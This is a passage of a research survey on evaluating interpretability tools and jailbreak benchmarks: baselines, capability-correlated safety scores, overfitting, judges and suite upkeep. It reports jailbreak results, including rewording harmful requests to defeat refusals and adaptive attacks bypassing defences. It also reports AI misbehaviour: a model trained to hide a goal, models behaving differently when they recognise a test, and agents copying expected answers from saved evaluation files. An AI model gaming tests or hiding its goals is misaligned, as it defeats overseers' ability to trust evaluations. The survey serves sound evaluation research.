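Suppose a tester gives the model a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is D, then a version with the options reordered so that the answer is B. A method proposes that certain features encode the position of the correct option. The tester copies the values of those features from the second run into the first. If the method is right, the model should now answer B to the original question. If the model still answers D, or its output changes in some other way, the method has picked the wrong features.

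The most successful method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses pairs of inputs like these to learn which directions to swap. SAE latents did no better than neurons, the individual numbers in the model's activations. This is a worse result for SAEs than scoring below DAS, because neurons are already part of the model and need no labels. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same suite, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions. The suite could therefore detect progress, though that progress did not come from better SAEs.

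Neurons may be a stronger baseline than many researchers assumed. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without an SAE. A suite can test this with little extra work by scoring the neurons too.

### SAEs as a tool for discovery

All four comparisons start from a concept the tester already knows, usually with labelled examples. Such comparisons favour supervised methods, whereas SAEs are attractive mainly because they need no labels and might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

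In a published exchange about DeepMind's results, Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and that this might be false however good the SAE is. Nanda replied that a method that finds a model's real concepts should at least come close to a probe on a task as important as detecting harmful intent. He also said most good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. The two positions are compatible. The probing results are strong evidence against using SAEs as classifiers, but much weaker evidence about their value for discovery.

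The best-known test of discovery is an auditing game from early 2025, in which teams searched for a goal that researchers had deliberately trained a model to hide. A research digest, *paper highlights march 25*, reports that a team without access to the model's internals or training data failed to find the goal. In a later analysis of eight techniques, searching the training data and examining SAE latents were the most effective. Marks, who worked on the game, later said that semantic search, a baseline that finds texts by meaning, had also performed well. The planted goal may have been easier to trace than one that arises by accident. The game is therefore evidence that SAEs can help find hidden goals, but not that they are the only way or clearly the best way to do so.

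Marks emphasizes another use of SAEs more, removing an unwanted concept when nobody has labels that isolate it. SHIFT, the method behind SCR, does this with SAE latents. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well on this task. SCR scores don't include that comparison, so they can't show whether the task requires an SAE.

An SAE can also miss most of the features it is meant to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. So although finding a matching latent can suggest that a concept is present, failing to find one is poor evidence that it is absent.

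More recent evidence for discovery comes from a different tool, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The team trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, without telling it what to look for, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team checked these findings with other methods. In an automated test, AI agents with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These results strengthen the case for unsupervised discovery but do not show that SAEs are the best way to do it.

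### What laboratories use in late 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial shift by Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring a model's activations and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

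Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

SAEs remain in use alongside newer tools. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that works on averages over whole conversation turns. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. A laboratory can't use a suite that accepts only SAEs to choose between these tools.

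### Safety scores that rise with capability

Similarly, when a new language model scores higher than an old one on a safety suite, the score alone does not show whether the cause is safety training or greater general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely safety scores correlate with general capability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. If $B$ is the resulting table, with a row for each model and a column for each test, they looked for the weights $v$ that make the weighted totals differ most between models. This is the first principal component of the data. Model $i$'s capability score is then

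$$C_i = (Bv)_i.$$

That single number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. The team then turned every safety measure round, where necessary, so that higher meant safer. An attack success rate (ASR), for example, became the share of attacks that failed. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability and safety scores. For $n$ models without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

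where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both measures except that the last two swap places, $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
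| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the first three safety tests in the table are at least as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test is. A developer could raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

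How a team measures a property can matter as much as which property it measures. Ren and colleagues, for example, scored models' calibration on a knowledge test in two ways. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. RMS calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy directly, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.955. That score can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on one model, but it is misleading for ranking different models.

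Resistance to jailbreaks followed capability much less closely in HarmBench's first run. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, and Llama 2 7B was among the harder to attack despite a below-average capability score of −1.86 in Ren's analysis. But if the judge requires a useful answer, as StrongREJECT's does, a weak model may look safe because it can't give one. A jailbreak suite should therefore report the correlation with capability separately for each definition of success.

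These correlations are rough. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low, but with 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is larger because several models belong to the same families. A high correlation means that a higher score alone is not evidence of a better safety technique. The test can still be useful, since some dangerous mistakes do become rarer as models improve. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good.

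A more capable model can also get a better safety score because it is better at recognising the test. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering with this single direction revealed a problem that a correlation across older models would have missed.

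### Baselines that a suite must include

A suite should include the method that a competent practitioner would use if the kind of method under test did not exist. That baseline needs the same test items, the same labelled data and as much tuning as the new method gets. In practice, this means:

- for steering, prompting and fine-tuning;
- for detecting a known concept, logistic regression on raw activations and difference-in-means;
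- for locating a variable, raw neurons and a supervised method such as DAS;
- for discovering unknown behaviour, searching the training data and questioning the model, with the same time limit;
- for jailbreaks, the plain request repeated as often as the attack may try;
- for ranking models by safety, their general capability scores, with the correlation reported.

Builders should add a crude baseline, such as counting words or an SAE with random parts, to check whether the task is too easy. They should also report results with and without labels. AxBench's detection scores would have been much harder to interpret if Wu and colleagues had not let the SAE use the labels too.

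Equal tuning is the step teams are most likely to neglect. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team recalls that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they worked hard on a baseline. Baselines usually cost little. AxBench's price is less than $0.00006 per generated example, so 144 training texts for each of 500 concepts cost under $5. A suite's maintainers can run the baselines once and publish the scores, so that each new paper reports its margin over the best non-SAE method as well as its rank among SAEs.

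## Telling progress from overfitting to the suite

A good baseline shows whether a method is useful when its paper comes out. In later years, many teams adjust their methods to the same requests, attacks and judge, and some of their higher scores may come only from fitting the suite more closely. This can happen in four ways, each of which leaves different signs.

| What a team does | How it would show |
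|---|---|
| Picks the best of many variants by their scores on the test items | The winner's lead shrinks on new items drawn in the same way |
| Trains a model on the test items or close copies | The model does better on the suite's items than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty |
| Optimises an attack against the judge | The attack's score falls more than its rivals' when someone else judges the same responses |
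| Builds a defence against a fixed list of attacks | The defence stops the listed attacks but not others |

A team can do any of these things without intending to cheat.

### Picking the best of 50 variants

Suppose a team tests 50 variants of an attack on 100 requests and publishes the best one. All 50 have a true success rate of 50%, and their results are independent. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about

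$$0.5 + 2.25\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.61.$$

The top scorer among 50 variants tested on 100 requests looks 11 points better than it is. With HarmBench's 410 test requests, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the false gain is about 6. The false gain grows slowly with the number of variants. Testing 10,000 variants on the 100 requests, instead of 50, would raise it from 11 points to about 19.

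Real variants' results are correlated, because two versions of one attack tend to succeed on the same easy requests and fail on the same difficult ones. If the suite happens to have many easy requests, all 50 scores rise together, which doesn't help any variant beat the others. Only luck that the variants don't share can produce a false winner. If any two variants' results have correlation $\rho$, the false gain is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if they were independent.

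*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They therefore differed on 15% of the images instead of 38%, which gives $1 - \rho \approx 0.15/0.38 \approx 0.4$, or a correlation of about 0.6. If attack variants were equally similar, the false gains of 11 and 6 points would shrink to about 7 and 3.5.

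Testing a new attack and its baseline on the same requests also cancels the chance variation they share, so the difference between them is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. But pairing doesn't remove the bias from selecting the best variant. The best of 50 such variants would still score about 7 points higher, on average, than an equally good baseline.

A team can overfit to the suite more by using each score to design its next variant. According to Mania and colleagues, the error from $k$ variants fixed in advance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ on $n$ test items, while a simple strategy that combines variants according to their earlier scores can raise it to about $\sqrt{k/n}$. They wanted to explain why this worst case doesn't seem to happen in practice.

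### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle competitions

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test sets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) built new versions of both, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet.

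Such a drop can have several causes. Let $L_S$ be a classifier's error rate on the old test set, $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new one, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error rates on the wider populations of images behind them. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Overfitting makes $L_S$ lower than $L_D$. The difference $L_D - L_{D'}$ reflects how much harder the new images are. The difference $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ comes from chance variation in which new images were sampled, and it was small here because the new sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images.

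When a classifier scores lower on a new test set, the cause could be overfitting to the old test or harder images, and comparing many classifiers can help distinguish the two. If overfitting caused the drop, later classifiers' advantage should shrink on the new images, because they have had more chances to overfit. Recht and colleagues found that the advantage grew. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier beat an early neural network by 9.9 points on the old test and by 18 points on the new one. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the rankings hardly changed.

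Scores on the new images probably fell because the images were harder. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of ImageNet candidates, varying how readily human labellers had recognised the images. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below accuracy on the original test set to 2 points above it. A lower score on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the fresh items are as difficult as the original ones. The results also don't rule out overfitting that lowers every classifier's score by the same amount.

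Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see as they work, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little sign of overfitting, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

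*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a particle physics contest in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth among nearly 2,000 participants. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that competitors can easily overfit a public leaderboard, but its examples come partly from the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so they don't show how common the problem is.

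### Why attack and defence may be different

These results are most reassuring for comparisons of attacks on a fixed set of target models, which resemble comparisons of classifiers on fixed images. Even for these comparisons, the small size of safety suites is a problem. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the best of 50 independent variants would gain only half a percentage point by luck. Several of the Kaggle competitions with unusually large gaps had small test sets, including one with 209 public items and one with 400. HarmBench is about that size, and JailbreakBench is smaller.

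The results are much less reassuring for defences. An attacker can study a new defence and look for a way around it, whereas an image doesn't change in response to a new classifier. A classifier's score estimates its average accuracy on similar images, but the claim that a defence is robust covers inputs nobody has written yet, including those most likely to break it. A defence could keep its rank on a thousand fresh requests under the same attacks and still fail against a new attack.

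### A defence trained against one attack

A clear example from HarmBench's first run is R2D2, a defence by Mazeika and colleagues that trains a model to refuse while the GCG attack keeps generating new inputs against it. They applied it to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without the defence. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on HarmBench's text requests for both models and for Llama 2 7B, whose developers had trained it against attacks written by people.

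| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 64 points but TAP's by only about 6. The model trained with it looks much safer than Llama 2 7B under GCG but much less safe under TAP. The defence did generalise to some extent, since every attack became less successful, including AutoDAN, which works differently from GCG. Mazeika and colleagues note that the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG and suggest training against several kinds of attack.

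The average over all attacks hides this weakness. Seven of the 16 methods in HarmBench's text results are GCG, its two variants and four related text-optimisation methods. R2D2's average ASR is 2.7% on those seven and 31.4% on the other nine. The overall average, 18.9%, would have been higher if the suite had included fewer methods like GCG. A defence can therefore score well by stopping whichever family of attacks is most common in a suite.

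In this case, the shared suite exposed the problem. A paper that tested R2D2 only against GCG would have reported almost complete success. But a suite can only expose weaknesses to the attacks it contains. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

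This is the strongest evidence for concern in either field. The designers may have tuned their defences to a list of attacks, or the original tests may just have been weak. Either way, readers would have been wrong to treat the low rates as evidence of robustness.

### Fresh and reworded requests

The main jailbreak suites publish their requests, so a developer can easily train on them, even by accident. Overlap between suites makes this more likely. Almost half of JailbreakBench's requests come from older sets, so training a model on those sets also trains it on part of JailbreakBench.

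Checking for exact overlap between training data and a test is simple. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found that 37 of the 440 requests in the refusal test SORRY-Bench were also in its training data, and removed them from the test. Removing overlap doesn't prevent a model from learning to refuse only the kinds of requests it was trained on. On another test, the trained model refused only 17% of 200 unsafe requests, compared with 59% for the original model, probably because the training had covered different kinds of requests.

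Golchin and Wetter report the largest drops on reworded requests. They rewrote requests from three suites, keeping the harmful purpose but removing the openly incriminating language, and tested ten models. Average ASR rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT. Models that refuse nearly all of a suite's requests can thus comply with most of them once they are reworded.

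However, the rewording also disguised the requests, so these results don't show that the models had memorised the originals. The models may instead have learned to refuse incriminating language in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers could write new requests in the same blunt style as the originals. Models that refused the originals much more often than the new requests had probably trained on them, while equal refusal rates would make memorisation unlikely.

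*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guardrail models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe, on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of one IBM Granite Guardian model fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

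These gaps are also weak evidence of contamination. The new prompts put harmful aims in plausible professional settings, so they were harder to recognise than most of the public ones. The public set also contained hundreds of harmless prompts, which raise the score of a guardrail that rarely flags anything. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 51.1% on the public prompts and 24.8% on the new ones, but it caught only 21.8% of all the harmful prompts in the study, so it was probably about as bad at recognising the harmful public ones. Young acknowledges that differences in prompt style could explain the results and that he cannot prove contamination.

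*GuardNet* (2026) attributes an even larger drop to memorisation. One detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on JailbreakBench's requests. But its developers designed it to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and JailbreakBench's plain requests contain no hidden instructions.

Agents can know the answers to a test without having trained on it. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents could open saved files from previous evaluations, and some copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% after the researchers removed the files and the agents' tools.

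Nobody seems to have rebuilt AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench as carefully as Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. Researchers would need to write new requests from the same policies, match the originals in difficulty and style, and rerun many models and attacks. Contamination of the jailbreak suites is plausible, but its size will remain unknown until someone does this.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

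Many attacks improve an input step by step, using an automatic score to decide which changes to keep. If that score comes from the judge that also decides the final result, the search may find inputs that fool the judge instead of real jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had evaluated attacks directly on the metric those attacks optimised. An attack without access to the judge's verdicts can still benefit from the judge's mistakes by collecting many responses, because any one of them may be wrongly marked as a success.

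A second judge can expose the problem if it scores both the new attack and its rivals. Suppose a new attack scores 70% and an old one 55%, but both score 50% when people grade the same responses. The 15-point lead then came entirely from the first judge. If both scores had instead fallen by 15 points, the first judge would have been equally lenient to both attacks, and the lead would have been real.

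Researchers have plenty of evidence that judges make different mistakes on different attacks, but less about how much attack designers have exploited this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that it is unclear whether new attacks actually succeed more often or are just better at exploiting judges. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) finds that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes a judge that splits the decision into simpler tasks and is designed to avoid false positives, but warns that attacks might be adapted to fool this judge too.

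People who develop judges can overfit as well. In one project described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement was 51.9%. The judge was not assessing jailbreaks, but any team that tunes a judge on a few hundred responses and reports its accuracy on those same responses runs the same risk.

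### Sparse autoencoders

The studies covered here provide no direct evidence of overfitting to SAEBench. None of them takes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tuned on the suite's metrics and compares their gains on the suite with their gains on new concepts.

Training on the test items is less of a worry for SAEs, because they learn from unlabelled activations and have no answers to memorise. Choosing variants by their scores is a greater risk, since some of the metrics are noisy. For SCR with 500 latents removed, repeated scores of the same SAE have a standard deviation of about 0.022. The best of ten equally good SAEs would therefore score about 0.034 above the group's average by luck, even before counting differences between training runs.

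Researchers can also design an SAE to do well on one metric, as Bussmann and colleagues did with Matryoshka SAEs and absorption. That isn't overfitting if absorption matters and the improvement holds for concepts other than the first letters of words, which the metric tests.

A team could test for overfitting directly, with fairly little effort, by choosing its SAE's settings on half of the 113 datasets in the sae-probes metric and then comparing its lead over a baseline on both halves. If the lead is much smaller on the unused half, the team has overfitted. Researchers would need new datasets to check a published design, because its designers may have used all 113.

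### What protection costs

Holding out test items is the easiest protection against overfitting. A team chooses its variant on HarmBench's development requests and runs only the winner on the test requests, so the selection doesn't inflate the test score. *Membrane* (2026) does this for a defence that learns from past requests, starting with 80 development requests and scoring the defence on 320 others. Choosing a variant on fewer requests is less reliable, because a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.6 points with 80 requests. The protection also weakens when a team revises its method after seeing test results, or when a test request closely resembles one used for development.

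Held-out judges take more computing time. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one model's scores guide the attack, but a success counts only if at least four of five other judges, from five model families, rate the response harmful. An earlier panel of three worked badly because one judge confirmed nearly every response.

The stricter rule reduces false positives but is likely to miss some real jailbreaks. A shared panel, like a single shared judge, can be less accurate on some models than on others, so the study's claim that using the same panel for every model preserves the differences between them is too optimistic.

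Private test sets make it harder to train on the test items or pick the variant that scores best on them. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones for official grading, plus reserve prompts that can replace some of the confidential ones to check for overfitting. Writing so many prompts is expensive, and someone trusted has to run the tests. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) acknowledges that hiding prompts conflicts with the openness that builds trust. Outsiders found AdvBench's duplicates and the harmless requests in other sets only because the prompts were public.

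Even a private test set leaks information through its scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed limiting this feedback by showing competitors a new score only if it clearly improves on their previous best. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that this method can allow severe overfitting when the test set is small, so it is a doubtful solution for a suite with 100 requests.

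Adaptive testing is the only one of these protections that directly checks whether a defence can withstand an attacker who knows about it, but it also requires the most resources. Nasr and colleagues used large amounts of computing power and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. A better attacker might succeed where others failed, so surviving the test doesn't prove that a defence is safe. Defences that fail can still be valuable if they make attacks slower or more expensive, which the study did not try to measure.

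Adaptive tests also give up some of the comparability that suites were built for. Nasr and colleagues chose different attacks for different defences and warn that the attacks' success rates are not necessarily comparable. Still, they tested the jailbreak defences on HarmBench's requests, so a suite can keep its requests fixed while attackers adapt. A defence paper could report results against both the suite's standard attacks, for comparison with earlier work, and an adaptive attack with a stated budget.

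## Getting a suite adopted, keeping it current and counting what a new paper adds

A suite makes papers comparable only if every team runs it unchanged. Most researchers seem to accept this in principle. Chouldechova and colleagues list seven widely cited jailbreak papers that stress the need for standard testing conditions. But jailbreak researchers have not settled on one standard, whereas sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers largely have.

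### Many jailbreak suites and one old set of requests

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench all appeared in the first half of 2024. EasyJailbreak, a framework for assembling attacks from reusable parts, came out the same year. Chu, Liu and colleagues' survey of 17 attacks became JailbreakRadar, whose judge other papers now use. GuidedBench followed in 2025 with written guidelines for the judge. TeleAI-Safety (December 2025) and OpenRT (2026) are frameworks that combine attacks, requests and judges. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 jailbreak benchmarks published by November 2024, before GuidedBench, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT existed.

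Many new suites fill a gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that JailbreakBench supports adaptive attacks and aims for a more accessible testing procedure than HarmBench's. But academic incentives also favour starting a suite over maintaining one. Chu, Shen and colleagues argue that researchers earn good reviews and citations for new research whatever the state of its code, and that the early-career researchers who mostly use the code have to repair it.

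No central record shows which suites later papers actually run. Studies from 2026 suggest that many teams take parts from several:

- The researchers behind *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) took 520 requests from AdvBench, 300 from HarmBench and more from two other sets, then applied six jailbreaks of their own choosing.
- For *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers considered the requests of AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. They then compared four judges with human labels and adopted HarmBench's, which was right about 82% of responses in one setting and 90% in another.
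- Nguyen and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and StrongREJECT's rubric, but with a different judging model.
- Even *Jailbreak Foundry*, a project meant to standardise testing, used AdvBench for its joint run, with GPT-4o as judge.

AdvBench therefore remains in use more than two years after Mazeika and colleagues showed how repetitive it is.

*Jailbreak Foundry* also lists how 30 attacks were originally tested. Of the 26 that came out after JailbreakBench, 19 used AdvBench and seven used JailbreakBench's requests. These counts don't show how popular each set is, because the project excluded papers that used neither and gave priority to AdvBench. Only one of the seven attacks tested on JailbreakBench's requests is listed with the suite's own judge, Llama 3 70B. The true number could be slightly higher, since the project sometimes replaced an impractical judge with GPT-4o, but most of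 these teams evidently used the requests without the rest of the suite.

The repository that Chao and colleagues maintain fits this pattern. In one snapshot, it had 394 stars on GitHub, but its software had only 323 downloads in a month. The download count excludes anyone who fetches the requests separately, which is easy to do. Entering an attack on the leaderboard takes more work because a team has to submit inputs for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, two models from 2023.

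Some suites are also hard to run. Chu, Shen and colleagues studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. Two of the researchers independently spent up to four hours trying to run each benchmark. By their percentages, 12 ran unmodified, nine ran after repairs, three did not run and seven had no public code. Benchmarks with working code gained citations faster than those without any code. So did benchmarks with a prominent author, whereas tidy code made no measurable difference. These are correlations, and citations are a rough measure of use, but the results suggest that maintainers should get the code working before tidying it.

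Repairs can also make results less comparable. When an update to OpenAI's software library broke several benchmarks, one tester rewrote the affected code and the other added a layer to translate between the old and new versions. Both repairs worked, but two research teams could report results on the same benchmark after running different code. Chu, Shen and colleagues did not measure how much such repairs change the scores.

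### Why SAE researchers settled on one suite

Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. He helped build it, so a count of the papers that use it would be better evidence. Still, SAEBench has no obvious rival as a general test of SAE quality.

A likely reason is that SAEBench is hard to replace. A jailbreak team can download a list of requests and ask a language model to judge the responses, but an SAE team without SAEBench has to write tests such as RAVEL itself and train rival SAEs for comparison. SAE researchers also change the language models they study less often. They can still learn from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, while readers of a jailbreak paper usually want results on the newest models.

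SAE researchers have also improved their existing suite. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets became a new metric in SAEBench, whereas improvements to jailbreak judging have tended to become new suites or new judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* points out that jailbreak teams then check their chosen judges separately, repeating much of the same work. The drawback of sharing one suite is that a flaw in one metric, like those Chanin found in SCR and TPP, affects most of the field at once.

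### Suites kept by institutions

A research team often moves on after publishing a suite. Institutions can pay people to keep one working.

Inspect Evals is a library of tests for Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described it as a collection of dozens of community-contributed tests, developed with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It now has more than 200, covering general abilities as well as safety. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) draws on the experience of running the library and concludes that such a project needs more specialised infrastructure, statistical rigour and community coordination than ordinary software does.

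A London nonprofit called Generality Labs now maintains the inspect-evals library and accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the 23 November release. Others can report a fault, with logs that demonstrate it, or add their own test to a register that links to their code. This should keep the core library more consistent, but contributors presumably have to maintain the tests they register.

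A shared harness can spread faster than a shared suite. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, says in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it dropped its own framework because its needs overlapped with the institute's, Inspect had features the framework lacked, and Inspect's developers answered questions within hours. But two teams that use Inspect can still choose different requests and judges.

MLCommons keeps tighter control of its tests. Its jailbreak benchmark builds on AILuminate. Version 0.5 (October 2025) introduced a comparison of each model's responses with and without attacks, and version 0.7 (February 2026) was only a classification of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) reports the first complete run, with 264 harmful prompts, 11 attacks and eight open-weight models. Attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this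 increase of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

MLCommons does not say which attacks it used, partly to stop developers from training against them. Authorised reviewers can inspect the attacks, but other researchers can't repeat the run or add a new attack. So the benchmark is much more useful for comparing models than for comparing the attacks in new papers.

Its judge is also weak. On responses with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. The labelled responses were probably much harder to judge than the rest, many of which must have been plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the main results. MLCommons itself warns against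 treating those results as precise.

### Rebuilding 30 attacks with AI agents

A suite of attacks goes out of date as new attacks appear, and engineers may take weeks or months to add each one by hand. *Jailbreak Foundry*, released in February 2026, used AI agents to do this work. One agent turned a jailbreak paper into a detailed plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan line by line. The system then measured the attack success rate (ASR) using the original paper's requests, target model and, where practical, judge. If the result was more than 10 percentage points below the published ASR, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them.

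The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, or about 14 hours in total. The new ASRs averaged only 0.26 points above the published ones, in large part because positive and negative gaps cancelled out. The average absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. Of the 30 attacks, 18 came within five points of the published ASR and six missed it by more than ten.

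The published figures show two reasons why the average gap is so close to zero. First, the 22 attacks with usable original code scored about 2 points too high, while the eight that the agents rebuilt from the paper alone scored about 4.5 points too low. Second, only attacks that scored too low received extra repairs. These raised six attacks by an average of 8.6 points, which adds about 1.7 points to the average for all 30. Without them, the average gap would have been about −1.5.

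A rebuilt attack can also outperform the original. The largest overshoot, from 68% to 88%, came partly from more reliable retries after a failed attempt. That version may test a model better, but it isn't a faithful copy of the original attack.

In a separate experiment, the team rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average ASR was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. One attack's ASR was 48.6 points higher with the code. These five were not a random sample, but they show that a paper's text can omit details that change ASR by more than the claimed improvement over earlier attacks.

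The project is good evidence that others can reproduce most of these published ASRs under similar conditions. It doesn't show that the ASRs were valid, because if the original judge accepted useless responses, a faithful reproduction will too. The sample covers only text attacks that don't need the target's weights, and most were tested on one target model. The ASRs also may not hold under new conditions. When MLCommons ran attacks for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, it could not reach some published ASRs, and it attributes this to differences in the target models and in the definition of success.

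The *Jailbreak Foundry* team then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. Some of the results were:

| Target model | Average ASR | Attacks with an ASR of 0% | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
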